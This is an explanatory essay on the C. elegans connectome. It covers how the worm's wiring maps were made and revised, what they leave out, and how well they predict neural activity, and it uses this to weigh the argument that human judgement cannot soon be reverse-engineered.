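# What the C. elegans connectome shows about the limits of reverse-engineering human decision-making

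## What is the argument from the worm to the human brain?

*Caenorhabditis elegans* (*C. elegans*) is a transparent soil roundworm about one millimetre long. Biologists use it in thousands of experiments, partly because its body is small and regular. The usual adult form, a hermaphrodite, has exactly 302 neurons, the cells that carry signals through a nervous system. In 1986 Sydney Brenner and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published a nearly complete map of how those neurons connect, which neuroscientists now call a connectome. After decades of further work, nobody yet has a complete working model of the worm's nervous system.

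Many people argue that if scientists cannot work out how a worm's 302 mapped neurons produce its behaviour, nobody should expect to reverse-engineer human judgement, or copy it into a machine, in the near future. The human brain has some 86 billion neurons and no such map. Neuroscientists, philosophers and popular writers have all used the argument, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

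### How the argument took shape

The best-known statement of this argument is in *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum by Koch and Tononi, neuroscientists who study consciousness and worked with detailed simulations of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They doubted that modelling the brain would give engineers the insight to build a conscious machine within a few decades, and they offered the worm as a "sobering lesson". Scientists had traced its roughly 6,000 chemical synapses (contacts where one neuron releases a transmitter, a molecule that excites or inhibits the next cell), yet more than twenty years later there was "still no working model of how this minimal nervous system functions". They added that the human brain has a couple of hundred trillion synapses, whose strengths change constantly, and that a simulation would depend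 on millions of parameters whose values are known only vaguely.

They used the worm to argue only against copying a brain in detail. They still expected machines to become conscious eventually, and they favoured starting from a simplified, mammal-like architecture and evolving it.

On 2 April 2012, Sebastian Seung of MIT, the best-known advocate of mapping neural wiring on a large scale, debated research priorities with Anthony Movshon of New York University at Columbia University. Seung argued that the way to understand perception, memory and psychiatric disorders was to trace every connection between neurons. According to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, Movshon replied that people had built elegant experiments on the worm's map, but "that connectome by itself has not explained anything". Hutton's recap, *Brain Brawl*, records Movshon's more general objection that even if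 researchers could see every connection, they might not be able to work out what computation the physical substrate carries out.

Movshon's complaint rests on the limits of a connectome, which is a still picture of chemical synapses and of gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between two cells. Biologists make one by slicing dead tissue thinly, photographing the slices under an electron microscope and tracing the cells from slice to slice. The picture does not show the living animal's neural activity or neuromodulation, in which molecules that linger in the fluid around neurons change how the cells respond, so that one circuit can work in several ways. To record activity, researchers use calcium imaging. They give neurons a fluorescent protein that brightens when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the neuron fires, and film the glow. To test cause and effect, they use optogenetics,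 adding light-sensitive proteins so that a beam of light can switch chosen neurons on or off.

Worm biologists defended the map as useful. Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University told Scientific American that much of what her field knows about the worm's rapid behaviours came "through and with the connectome". Oliver Hobert of Columbia compared it to a road map, which shows where cars can drive but not when or where they are driving. Many in the field came to describe a connectome as necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system.

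Popular writers have been blunter. In *Attention Ray Kurzweil*, a 2013 Big Think column, Tom Hartsfield compared the worm's 302 neurons with the human brain's 100 billion (the older round figure). He told Kurzweil, a futurist known for predicting that people will upload their minds to computers, that a comprehensive simulation of the human brain was not feasible in the near future, though it might come some day. Cogburn and Cogburn go further in their 2025 essay *The Simulation That Failed*. They call the worm the ideal case for anyone who thinks that copying a brain's structure is enough to copy a mind, since every hermaphrodite has the same neural layout. Because the simulations fail even for the worm, they conclude that mind uploading is a "metaphysical fantasy" and that recreating human intelligence is "almost certainly impossible".

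People who doubt materialism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, also cite the worm. Mind Matters' *Even a worm's brain proves hard to explain*, a post from autumn 2025, discusses a Princeton study that found many differences between the worm's wiring and the routes its signals follow. The post says that if such a simple nervous system resists a quick materialist account, readers should consider a human brain of 86 billion neurons "intersecting with an immaterial mind". The worm findings don't particularly support this reading, because someone who thinks the mind is entirely physical would expect the same difficulty wherever important measurements are missing. Andrew Leifer, one of the Princeton researchers, also offered physical reasons for the mismatch, saying that signals do not always take the shortest path and that neurons can communicate in ways beyond the "wires" that connect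 them.

### The difference in size

All these versions of the argument depend on scale. The table's worm and mouse counts come from Schons (2025), *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, an introduction by the physician who led a large survey of the field. The fly brain count comes from Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, an essay by a researcher who is trying to simulate the worm. The human count comes from Scientific American.

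| Animal | Neurons | Multiple of the worm | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 1 | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 (brain) | about 460 | Whole brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 230,000 | Samples of up to about 1 cubic millimetre |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 285 million | No complete map |

*Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a newer, larger map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons.

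Neuron counts understate the difference between worm and human. The worm has roughly 7,000 synapses and the human brain about 100 trillion, which is about fourteen billion times as many. The average human neuron has some fifty times as many connections as the average worm neuron. Recordings also cover a much smaller share of the human brain. Schons estimates that the best recordings with single-cell resolution cover about half of the worm's neurons, one or two per cent of the fly's and the mouse's, and close to none of a human's.

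### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The worm is the simplest case: its nervous system is the smallest that scientists know well.
2. Scientists have had its wiring diagram since 1986.
3. They still cannot derive its behaviour from that diagram.
4. The human brain is vastly larger, and scientists have mapped far less of it.
5. So claims that anyone can soon replicate human judgement are premature.

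This argument goes from an easier case to a harder one, so it works only if the worm is easier in the respects that matter. The worm clearly has fewer cells, but many of its neurons do not fire spikes, the brief all-or-nothing electrical pulses on which mammalian neurons mostly rely. NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012), a biologist's account of the Columbia debate, reports that one commentator, Noah Gray, thought this made the worm irrelevant to the question. The biologist disagreed, since the worm at least points to the importance of each neuron's own electrical properties. Seung also suggested that the worm might be a special case, because it is technically hard to record from its neurons. The moderator, science writer Carl Zimmer, gave the good reply that if wiring makes an animal what it is, someone who has the wiring should not need the recordings.

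When Movshon said that scientists cannot derive the worm's behaviour, he meant that nobody has a comprehensive model of how its nervous system produces its full range of behaviour. Bargmann's reply about rapid behaviours does not contradict this. The claim would be false if it meant that scientists can derive none of the worm's behaviour, because in the 1980s Martin Chalfie used the wiring diagram to predict which cells drive the worm forwards and backwards, and confirmed the predictions by destroying those cells with a laser.

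It is also unclear what kind of failure this is. Wiring alone may not be enough to predict behaviour, which would be a limit of connectomes that better measurements of living worms might overcome. The limit would be much deeper if people would still fail with every measurement they wanted. Cogburn and Cogburn begin with the first claim (structure is not sufficient) and end with something close to the second (the worm cannot be simulated at all), but their evidence, that many factors interact and several are poorly understood, mostly supports the first.

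"Premature" is also a claim about time. Koch and Tononi spoke of the next few decades, and Hartsfield of the near future. A long record of failure can support such forecasts, but concluding that something is impossible also requires a reason to think the obstacle is permanent.

### Three conclusions

"Replicate human judgement" can mean simulating a human brain, explaining human decisions, or building a machine whose judgements match people's. Evidence from the worm is relevant to all three, but a conclusion about each needs its own premise that is not in the list above.

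Simulating a brain here means building an emulation, a model that reproduces the brain's internal activity and its responses to new interventions as well as its outward behaviour. In the Asterisk essay's test for the worm, a virtual worm on a virtual plate should react to a poke or a flash of light as the real one would, and keep doing so over time without accumulating errors. Realistic behaviour alone is weaker evidence of emulation than it looks. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body, trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and got highly realistic fly walking, a result they describe as biologically meaningless.

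The failure to emulate the worm counts against human emulation only if whatever blocks the first would block the second at least as badly. People disagree about what that obstacle is. The Asterisk essay attributes the long failure to a lack of tools for collecting the necessary data, and expects new microscopes, brighter calcium indicators and machine learning to supply it. On that view, the worm's history reflects the limits of the instruments of the 2010s. But the essay concedes that light penetrates only about 750 microns into tissue, so researchers can film activity across the whole brain only in very small animals. Its author hopes to learn from those animals how to predict activity from structure, so that filming would no longer be necessary.

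Explaining a decision is different from predicting it, because a model can predict well without helping its user understand. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives the example of the astronomer Ptolemy, whose system of circles upon circles predicted the planets' movements impressively for a thousand years. Newton's replacement was barely more accurate, but it covered orbits, falling apples and tides with a single law. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether AI systems that predict brain responses will help anyone understand brains.

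The worm counts against explaining human decisions only if such an explanation must start from the wiring and work upwards. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the task a system performs, the method it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the method. The worm illustrates how hard it is to infer the task from the parts. Explaining a choice by a person's goals, beliefs and habits does not require that inference, so the worm is not evidence against explanations of this kind.

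*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026), a paper on the design of AI systems, strengthens the case against working upwards by pairing the worm with a computer chip. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran three video games on a simulation of the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor with about 3,510 transistors whose connections were all on record, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to it. Removing certain single transistors stopped one game but not another. Those transistors did generic work that one program happened to need, but the result made it look as if the chip contained a "Donkey Kong" cell. None of the methods recovered the chip's functional blocks. *A Neuroscientist on the Limits of the “Cutting Edge” of His Field* (Mind Matters, 2025), by a neuroscientist using the pseudonym Joseph Green, makes the same pairing and concludes that neuroscience lacks a unifying theory more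 than it lacks data. The study is evidence against a set of methods, but the comparison with the brain is limited. People understand the 6502 because engineers designed it and can explain what each block is for, and nobody has a similar record for the brain.

Some people think we will have to explain the brain before we can simulate it. *Examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that if anyone ever uploads a human mind, they will first have worked out how brains function. If that is right, an obstacle to explaining the brain is also an obstacle to simulating it. It isn't necessarily an obstacle to matching human judgement, which might not require explaining or simulating the brain.

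The missing premise here is that a machine must work as a brain does to judge as well as one. Koch and Tononi did not hold this premise, but Cogburn and Cogburn do. They consider an intelligence that copies no particular human being, and reply that emotion and the body are essential parts of human intelligence. They support this partly with a proposed test in which an expert would try to tell a simulated worm from a real one, and the simulation must include the worm's body and surroundings. That test would show whether the simulation is a good copy of a worm, but not what a machine needs to make good decisions. Schons argues against the premise, pointing out that large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar applications, already surpass people in many cognitive tasks while having very little in common with brain tissue.

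A defender of the worm argument can still say that a system that judges as well as humans may not judge the way they do, with the same sensitivities, reasons and perhaps mistakes. The argument must then also assume that a record of what people say and choose does not contain enough information to meet this stricter standard. Schons notes that a language model trained on enough of one person's writing will come to match that person's word choices, preferences and opinions, and training it does not require a map of the person's neurons.

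## What does the worm's wiring diagram record, and what does it leave out?

The argument from the worm relies on a wiring diagram that scientists have had since 1986, but that first version had gaps and some errors. Later teams have redrawn it several times, and their counts of a worm's connections still differ. Even a flawless map would record only some of the ways the worm's neurons affect one another.

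### How biologists made the map

Brenner's group adopted the worm in the 1960s and planned to reconstruct its entire wiring. The worm is only 70 micrometres across, which gave them a reasonable chance of success, according to *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System*, a guide to the newer methods.

Biologists map the worm's nervous system with serial-section electron microscopy, in which they slice the worm, photograph each slice and trace the nerve fibres through the photographs. The slices are about 50 nanometres thick, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair, so a whole worm would yield about 20,000 of them. In any one photograph a nerve fibre is a small outline among many others, and the tracer has to find the same outline in each successive photograph until the fibre ends. The first map took more than a decade (Witvliet, Mulcahy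 and colleagues, 2021, *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*).

Tracers mark a chemical synapse where a fibre swells and holds a pool of vesicles, tiny packets of transmitter, next to a dark patch on the membrane. Gap junctions are harder to see, and every version of the map has probably missed some. Mapping is easier in the worm than in most animals because most of its neurons have only one or two unbranched fibres and make synapses on their neighbours as they pass. Each neuron also has a recognisable position and shape, so biologists can name it and find the same cell in another worm.

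Xu, Jarrell and colleagues (2013) later introduced Elegance, a program that speeds up the tracing by doing some of the work, in *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs*. They found that accuracy is still limited because some places in the images remain ambiguous no matter how carefully someone traces them.

### Four versions of the map

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues reported that the worm has 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, about 2,000 contacts from neurons onto muscles, and about 600 gap junctions. In *The beginning of connectomics*, Emmons (2015) calculates that 26 years passed before more powerful computers made new studies of this kind possible. In the meantime, biologists worked on fixing the original diagram.

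Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) made the largest repair to the 1986 map in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*. The map lacked the connections of 58 motor neurons (cells that drive muscles) in the ventral cord, the bundle of fibres along the worm's belly. The team recovered most of these from White's old photographs and handwritten notes, and took new photographs of the original slices to cover an undocumented stretch of the worm's back. They also checked that every synapse recorded as going from neuron A to neuron B was also recorded at B, and reconciled 561 that did not match. In all, they added or updated over 3,000 contacts.

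Their map has 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 gap junctions and 1,410 contacts onto muscles. It covers 279 neurons because they left out the 20 in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, and three others that make no synapses with other neurons. They estimated that it was about 90 per cent complete. It combines images of three partly photographed worms, one of them a male.

In 2019 Steven Cook, Scott Emmons and colleagues published maps of both sexes that include the muscles and other organs the neurons act on. They photographed a new male head, but for the hermaphrodite they marked up the old prints again. *Cook et al. 2019*, a page on the website of the virtual-worm project OpenWorm, lists their corrections. The 1986 map had mixed up the fibres of two neurons, DVB and PVT, where they cross, and had swapped the left and right members of the PVC pair partway along the body. Cook's team also moved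 several types of neuron from one category to another. For example, RMF had been classed as a motor neuron, but nobody could verify its contacts with muscle, so it is now classed as an interneuron, a cell that passes signals between other neurons.

In 2021, Witvliet and colleagues made new reconstructions of eight genetically identical hermaphrodites, ranging from a newly hatched larva to two young adults. The reconstructions covered only the brain, a ring of fibres around the pharynx with a cluster of cells beneath it. Three people independently marked the synapses in each animal, and a synapse counted only if at least two of them agreed on it.

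| Map | Animals | Coverage | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Several worms, combined | Most of the nervous system | 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses, about 600 gap junctions |
| 2011 | Parts of three worms, combined | Nervous system outside the pharynx | 279 neurons, 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 gap junctions |
| 2019, hermaphrodite | Mostly the 1986 photographs | Whole animal | 302 neurons, 132 muscles, 26 other cells |
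| 2019, male | Includes a new male head | Whole animal | 385 neurons, 155 muscles, 39 other cells |
| 2021 | Eight hermaphrodites, separately | Brain only | About 1,300 chemical synapses at hatching, about 8,000 in adults |

The adult brains in the 2021 study have more synapses than the 2011 map of almost the whole body. This is partly because the 2021 count includes synapses onto muscles and glia, the nervous system's supporting cells, and partly because the two teams differed in what they accepted as a synapse. *A weighted network analysis framework for the hourglass effect* reports 2,194 pairs of neurons with at least one chemical synapse between them in the 2011 map, and 3,565 in the 2019 hermaphrodite map, which has only one more neuron. Most of the 2019 map is based on the same photographs as the 2011 map, so differences between worms can't explain the increase.

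Cook's team had added 1,109 connections to the diagram of one of the original worms' brains. Witvliet and colleagues found that only 16 per cent of these also appeared in both of the new adults, which they took as a sign that Cook's team had used different criteria from White's. They also found mistakes in Cook's version, including a muscle for which it recorded only one of more than fifty synapses.

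### How much worms with the same genes differ

Biologists long described the worm's wiring as nearly fixed. Varshney and colleagues cited a reproducibility of more than 75 per cent from animal to animal. The Cogburns' essay relies on the stronger claim that every hermaphrodite has the same layout, which is true of the cells but not of the connections.

Witvliet and colleagues counted two cells as connected if they had at least one chemical synapse between them, and sorted connections by whether they persisted, grew or shrank consistently with age, or varied between worms without any pattern. About 43 per cent were in the last group. These were mostly weak, with an average of 1.4 synapses each in adults, against 6.6 for stable connections, so they accounted for only 16 per cent of all synapses. The other 84 per cent belonged to connections the worms share. Worms therefore look more individual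 when connections are counted than when synapses are. Both counts are correct, and which one to emphasise depends on how much a single synapse matters, which can't be determined from the photographs.

Most of the eight worms were of different ages, which makes it harder to separate individual differences from development. But the three adults with data (two new and one from 1986) also differed in about half of their connections. Connections from motor neurons to muscles varied least, and those from modulatory neurons, which release slow-acting chemicals into their surroundings, varied most. Connections among interneurons stayed largely the same from hatching to adulthood.

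Some of this variation may have no effect on the worm. Most worm synapses face two or three cells at once, and the team counted every cell within 100 nanometres of the release site as a potential partner. About 78 per cent of the synapses in variable connections share a release site with a stable connection. Many variable connections are therefore just an extra neighbour at an established site, and finding out whether that neighbour responds would require recording from living cells.

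Christopher Brittin and colleagues measured every place where neurons touch in a 36-micrometre stretch of the brains of one adult and one late larva, using the 1986 photographs, as OpenWorm's *Brittin et al. 2021* describes. A worm neuron forms synapses with only about 15 per cent of the cells it touches, so contact shows where synapses could form. Brittin's team concluded that the worm has a precisely wired core circuit embedded in a background of variable connections, and they proposed a reference map of the core alone. They had only two animals, of different ages, and so less evidence than Witvliet's team, but both teams found that part of the wiring is reliable and a good deal of it is not.

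### What an electron microscope cannot show

Electron micrographs show the shapes of dead cells, but they don't show many of the properties that determine how one neuron affects another. The most basic is the sign of a synapse, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. When Varshney and colleagues modelled the flow of activity through their map, they had to guess the signs roughly from the transmitter genes that each neuron uses. Even knowing the transmitter isn't always enough. A smell-sensing neuron called AWC releases glutamate onto two interneurons, AIB and AIY, and it excites the first and inhibits the second because they carry different glutamate receptors. Some gap junctions might also pass current in only one direction, but micrographs can't show whether they do, so the 2011 map represents them all as two-way.

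The wiring diagram leaves out receptors, the proteins that transmitters bind to. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) reports that the two RIM neurons release tyramine, a transmitter related to adrenaline, and make synapses onto 20 neurons. Tyramine receptors occur on 114 neurons, only seven of which receive a synapse from RIM. Using the synapses to guess which neurons respond to tyramine would miss the other 107.

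Researchers usually estimate a connection's strength by counting its synapses. Witvliet and colleagues found that this count gave similar results to measuring the synapses' size. Neither measures the voltage change a synapse causes, which also depends on how much transmitter the sender releases and how many receptors the receiving cell has. Where one synapse faces several cells, Witvliet's team estimated each cell's share by simulating how transmitter molecules spread from the release site. There is also no agreed ratio for converting between the strengths of chemical synapses and gap junctions, so any model that combines the two has to assume one.

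The wiring diagram also leaves out the timing of signals. Chemical synapses act within milliseconds and gap junctions faster still, while monoamines, a family of transmitters that includes dopamine and serotonin, act over seconds or longer. One substance can also act on two timescales. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) describes FLP-20, a neuropeptide (a small signalling protein) that the worm's touch-sensing neurons release. A burst after a touch briefly makes the worm more alert, whereas sustained release from the same neurons has long-term effects on circuits for smell.

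A neuron's electrical behaviour depends on the mix of ion channels in its membrane, which the wiring diagram doesn't record. Many worm neurons respond in a graded way, with a voltage that rises and falls smoothly with the input. But the smell neuron AWA can fire spikes, and the motor neuron RMD can rest at either of two voltages and jump between them. The wiring diagram gives no sign of these differences, and a simulation that gave all 302 neurons the same graded response would get at least these cells wrong.

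The wiring diagram can't show plasticity, the change of a worm's connections with experience, because making the map kills the worm. For example, worms reverse when someone taps their dish, but they reverse less and less as the tapping continues. Researchers can't photograph the same worm's synapses before and after it gets used to the taps. They can only compare different worms, whose wiring already differs for other reasons.

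A static map also leaves out internal states, such as hunger or lack of oxygen, which can change what a neuron does without changing its wiring. For example, the ASG neurons produce serotonin only when oxygen is low, so Bentley and colleagues left them out of their serotonin network. This matters because serotonin helps set the worm's behavioural state.

### Signals that travel without synapses

Biologists can recover some of the missing chemistry by combining the map with data on which genes each neuron uses. If one neuron makes a signalling molecule and another makes a receptor for it, biologists draw a connection, called an edge, from the first to the second. The two cells don't need to touch, since these molecules can diffuse through the fluid between cells.

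Bentley and colleagues mapped the network for four monoamines (dopamine, serotonin, tyramine and octopamine), drawing an edge from each neuron that releases one to each neuron with a matching receptor. Eighteen neurons release at least one of the four and 235 have a matching receptor, which makes 1,940 edges. Only 80 of these coincide with a chemical synapse or gap junction, so about 96 per cent of the monoamine network lies outside the wiring diagram. The monoamine network looks like a set of stars, with a few neurons broadcasting to most of the others.

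The neuropeptide network is much larger. The worm's genome has at least 159 genes for neuropeptide precursors, which yield more than 300 different peptides, and about 150 genes for known or likely peptide receptors, close to the human number. To draft a map of this network, Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues started from a laboratory screen of 55,384 possible peptide-receptor pairings. They kept the pairings that worked at low concentrations, which left 92 combinations of a peptide gene and a receptor gene. Then they used measurements of gene activity in single neurons to find which cells have each gene switched on. For this they applied the strictest available cut-off, after checking it against worms with fluorescent markers.

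Last, the team had to decide how far a peptide can travel. They compared four assumptions, from contact between neighbouring fibres to free travel throughout the body. Contact alone could not explain the data, because 21 of the 23 receptors tested for this appeared on at least one neuron that doesn't touch any source of the matching peptide. The team chose the two middle options, in which peptides reach cells with fibres in the same bundle (short range) or in the same region of the body, such as the head or tail (mid range).

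They then compared the networks' densities, meaning the number of edges divided by the number possible. Each of the 302 neurons could signal to the 301 others, so there are 302 × 301 = 90,902 possible edges. The synaptic network has a density of 0.025, or about 2,300 edges. The short-range peptide network has a density of 0.34, or about 31,000 edges, and the mid-range one has a density of 0.44. Only 1,522 pairs of neurons have both a chemical synapse and a possible peptide link. The synaptic density comes from the 2011 map. The higher 2019 count would raise it to about 0.046, but the short-range peptide network would still be more than seven times as dense.

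Some neurons that look isolated on the wiring diagram are well connected in the network of potential peptide signals. The two CAN neurons make no chemical synapses, yet a worm dies without them, and they send and receive many of these potential signals. The neurons of the pharynx have almost no synaptic links with the rest of the nervous system, but at least 90 per cent of their incoming peptide connections come from outside the pharynx.

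Each of these edges is only a possibility. Gene activity suggests that a neuron makes a peptide, but doesn't show whether or when the neuron releases it. A receptor that responds to a peptide in a laboratory dish might never be exposed to enough of it in a living worm. The map also doesn't show what happens inside the receiving cell, so these edges have no sign either. Genes can switch on or off with age or circumstances, which would change the network. If a third of all possible edges exist, knowing that a particular edge exists is little help in predicting what the receiving neuron will do.

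The draft probably also leaves out real signals, because some receptors have no known partner yet and the strict cut-off for gene activity misses some neurons. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues expect the true network to be denser than their version. I would not treat density as a measure of how much peptides influence behaviour, which only experiments on living worms can measure. Some of these experiments have since confirmed that peptides carry signals between neurons.

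### What the map has made possible

Chalfie worked out the worm's touch circuit by reading the wiring diagram and then destroying cells, which shows how useful the diagram can be when combined with experiments. A worm backs away from a light touch near its head and moves forward after a touch near its tail. The ALM and AVM neurons sense touch near the head, and the PLM neurons sense touch near the tail. These neurons connect to four pairs of interneurons that run along the ventral cord. Two pairs, AVA and AVD, drive the motor neurons for backward movement, and the other two, AVB and PVC, drive those for forward movement.

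The head-touch neurons have gap junctions with AVD and chemical synapses onto the forward pairs, and the tail-touch neurons have the reverse arrangement. Chalfie's group inferred that the gap junctions excite the escape movement and the chemical synapses suppress movement toward the touch. They could not have determined this from the photographs alone, but the map narrowed the search from 302 neurons to a handful, which they could kill one type at a time.

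Later researchers have added to the circuit. The version on OpenWorm's *Dataset* page on neuronal contacts includes two types of motor neuron that move the head, as well as the RIM neurons. RIM releases tyramine, which mostly reaches cells that have no synapse from RIM, so a full account of even this simple escape needs some of the chemistry that the wiring diagram omits.

Researchers can also use the map to form hypotheses about cells that nobody has studied. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, analysed the updated maps of both sexes and divided the network into ten communities of closely linked cells, which he matched with broad categories of behaviour. He also argued that the body-wall muscles do more than respond to neurons, since they appear to send sensory information back to them. These are proposals for experimenters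 to test, and Emmons notes that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are still unknown.

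## How well does the wiring predict the activity of the worm's neurons?

For decades biologists could not compare the wiring diagram with activity in a living brain, because they could not tell which neuron was which. By the mid-2010s they could film most of the neurons in a worm's head at once with calcium imaging, but they could not reliably identify them by position, because cell bodies sit in slightly different places in each worm. Yemini, Lin and colleagues solved this problem in *NeuroPAL* (2021) with a strain of worm whose neurons glow in a fixed colour scheme. Its 41 genetic markers, each active in its own set of neurons, give neurons different mixtures of four fluorescent proteins. Colour and position together identify each neuron, and the scheme leaves green light free for the protein used to measure activity.

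The team could now compare recordings of named neurons with the connectome. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, they found no correlation between the wiring and the recorded activity, though one might expect neurons with many synapses between them to tend to be active together. Eviatar Yemini, who led the study, says the finding was very controversial. Some colleagues could not believe it, and others saw "a natural distinction between hardware and software".

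The next year Manuel Zimmer's group at the University of Vienna got a similar result. They filmed spontaneous activity, which occurs without an experimental stimulus, and measured how closely each pair of neurons rose and fell together. *New Efforts to Relate Brain Structure and Function* (Simons Foundation, 2022) reports that chemical synapses between two neurons were a poor guide to whether they were active together, and gap junctions were only slightly better. The number of synapses made no difference. Two neurons on opposite sides of the brain that received similar inputs were often more closely correlated than two that were directly connected. Sharing a connection with a hub, a neuron with unusually many connections, also strongly predicted correlation, and inhibiting a few hubs disrupted the correlations across the brain. In Zimmer's data, the pattern of connections around a pair of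 neurons predicted their shared activity better than the direct connections between them.

Correlation is also a weak test of wiring. The activity of two neurons that both receive input from a third will rise and fall together even if the two aren't connected, and if a neuron stays quiet during the recording, the data show nothing about its connections. A correlation doesn't show which neuron is driving the other. To find that out, researchers have to activate one neuron and record the others.

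### Switching on one neuron at a time

Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton did this for almost every neuron in the worm's head. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) took Yemini's colour-coded worms and added a protein that activates a neuron under purple light. The activity indicator glows under blue light, so the team spent a long time looking for a pair of proteins that respond to different enough colours that filming the neurons would not also activate them.

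They held each worm still but awake under a microscope and focused a laser on a spot the size of one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. They repeated this every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, moving each time to another neuron, mostly chosen at random, and filming the other neurons throughout. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of all possible pairs in the head, counting neuron A's effect on neuron B separately from B's effect on A. They measured some pairs only once and others as many as 59 times.

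Neurons sometimes become active on their own, so a neuron that brightens after a stimulus may do so by coincidence. The team compared each pair's responses with what chance alone would produce, taking into account the size of the response, the number of repeats and the thousands of pairs tested. They called a pair functionally connected if its *q* value was below 0.05, which means that no more than about five per cent of the pairs on the list should be false positives. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, passed. A separate test picked out pairs that reliably showed no response, which the team called functionally non-connected. Many pairs passed neither test, so the result does not show that 94 per cent of pairs have no influence on each other.

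About 11 per cent of the functional connections were inhibitory. This is probably an underestimate, because inhibition is visible only in neurons that are already active.

The results partly fitted the wiring diagram. Directly wired pairs of neurons were more likely to be functionally connected than other pairs, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between two neurons rose. Left and right members of the same neuron type, which often share gap junctions, were eight times more likely to be functionally connected than random pairs. But functionally connected neurons were on average 2.1 steps apart in the diagram, and a large fraction of directly wired pairs were functionally non-connected.

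### Direct and effective influence

The experiment and the connectome measure different things, which explains the apparent contradiction in the last finding. The connectome records direct influence, from one neuron to the next across a single contact, while the experiment measures effective influence, the total result of every route a signal can take from the stimulated neuron to the one that responds.

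A toy circuit shows how far apart these can be. Suppose neuron A excites B with strength 0.5, B excites C with strength 0.8, and there is no synapse from A to C. Each neuron's steady activity is the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by the strength of the connection. If the experimenter gives A a constant input of 1, then:

- B = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- C = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

C responds to A, so the experimenter records a functional connection that is missing from the map.

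Now let C inhibit B, with strength −0.5. B and C depend on each other:

- B = 0.5 − 0.5C
- C = 0.8B

Substituting the second equation into the first gives B = 0.5 − 0.4B, so B = 0.5 / 1.4, or about 0.357, and C is about 0.286. The measured effect of A on B has fallen by more than a quarter, although the synapse from A to B has not changed.

Adding one synapse can make two connected neurons look unconnected. Suppose A also inhibits C directly, with strength −0.4. C's activity is then 0.8B − 0.4, and the circuit settles with B at 0.5 and C at 0. Stimulating A does not change C's activity, because the excitation that arrives through B cancels the direct inhibition. Someone who assumed that a synapse must produce a response would wrongly conclude that the map had an error or that the synapse did not work.

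The same rule works for any number of neurons. If **x** is the list of activities, **u** the inputs from outside, and W the table of connection strengths, then **x** = W**x** + **u**, so **x** = (I − W)⁻¹**u**, where I is the identity matrix. W contains the direct influences and (I − W)⁻¹ the effective ones. As long as the loops in the circuit are not too strong, the effective influences also equal I + W + W² + W³ + ..., where W covers routes of one step, W² routes of two steps, and so on.

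In principle, someone could run this calculation backwards to work out the direct strengths from the measured responses. Randi and colleagues mention the idea but think it might need cleaner recordings than theirs. Real neurons also don't simply add up their inputs, so the true calculation is harder than the toy version.

### Predicting the responses from the map

Because of these indirect routes, comparing synapse counts with the measured responses would not fairly test the wiring diagram. Randi's team therefore simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome, estimated its sign from the genes the two cells express, and made common assumptions about how quickly neurons respond. Then they stimulated the simulated neurons one by one and compared the responses with those of real worms.

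Pairs for which the simulation predicted a strong response did tend to have stronger ones, but overall agreement was poor. The team scored it with R², which is 1 for a perfect match, and the score across all pairs was below zero. This means that the predictions, even after the best possible rescaling, did worse than guessing the same average response for every pair.

Wrong guesses about the strengths and signs of connections could explain some of the mismatch. For example, the temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY with a neuropeptide. The team therefore fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, still allowing only connections on the map. The agreement improved but remained poor, which suggested that some signals were travelling by routes not on the map.

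To look for these, they repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. These worms lack a protein that helps neurons release neuropeptides and monoamines from packets called dense-core vesicles. If all the quick signals in the worm's head went through ordinary synapses and gap junctions, the mutation should have made little difference. But the mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring-based simulation somewhat better than those of normal worms, though the match was still poor.

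The neuron RID is the clearest example. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, and biologists already suspected that it signals mainly by releasing peptides. When the team stimulated it, the sensory neurons URX, ADL and AWB responded strongly. The simulation had predicted no response, because the shortest routes from RID to these neurons on the map take two or three steps and rely on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. All three types carry receptors for peptides that RID makes, and their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants.

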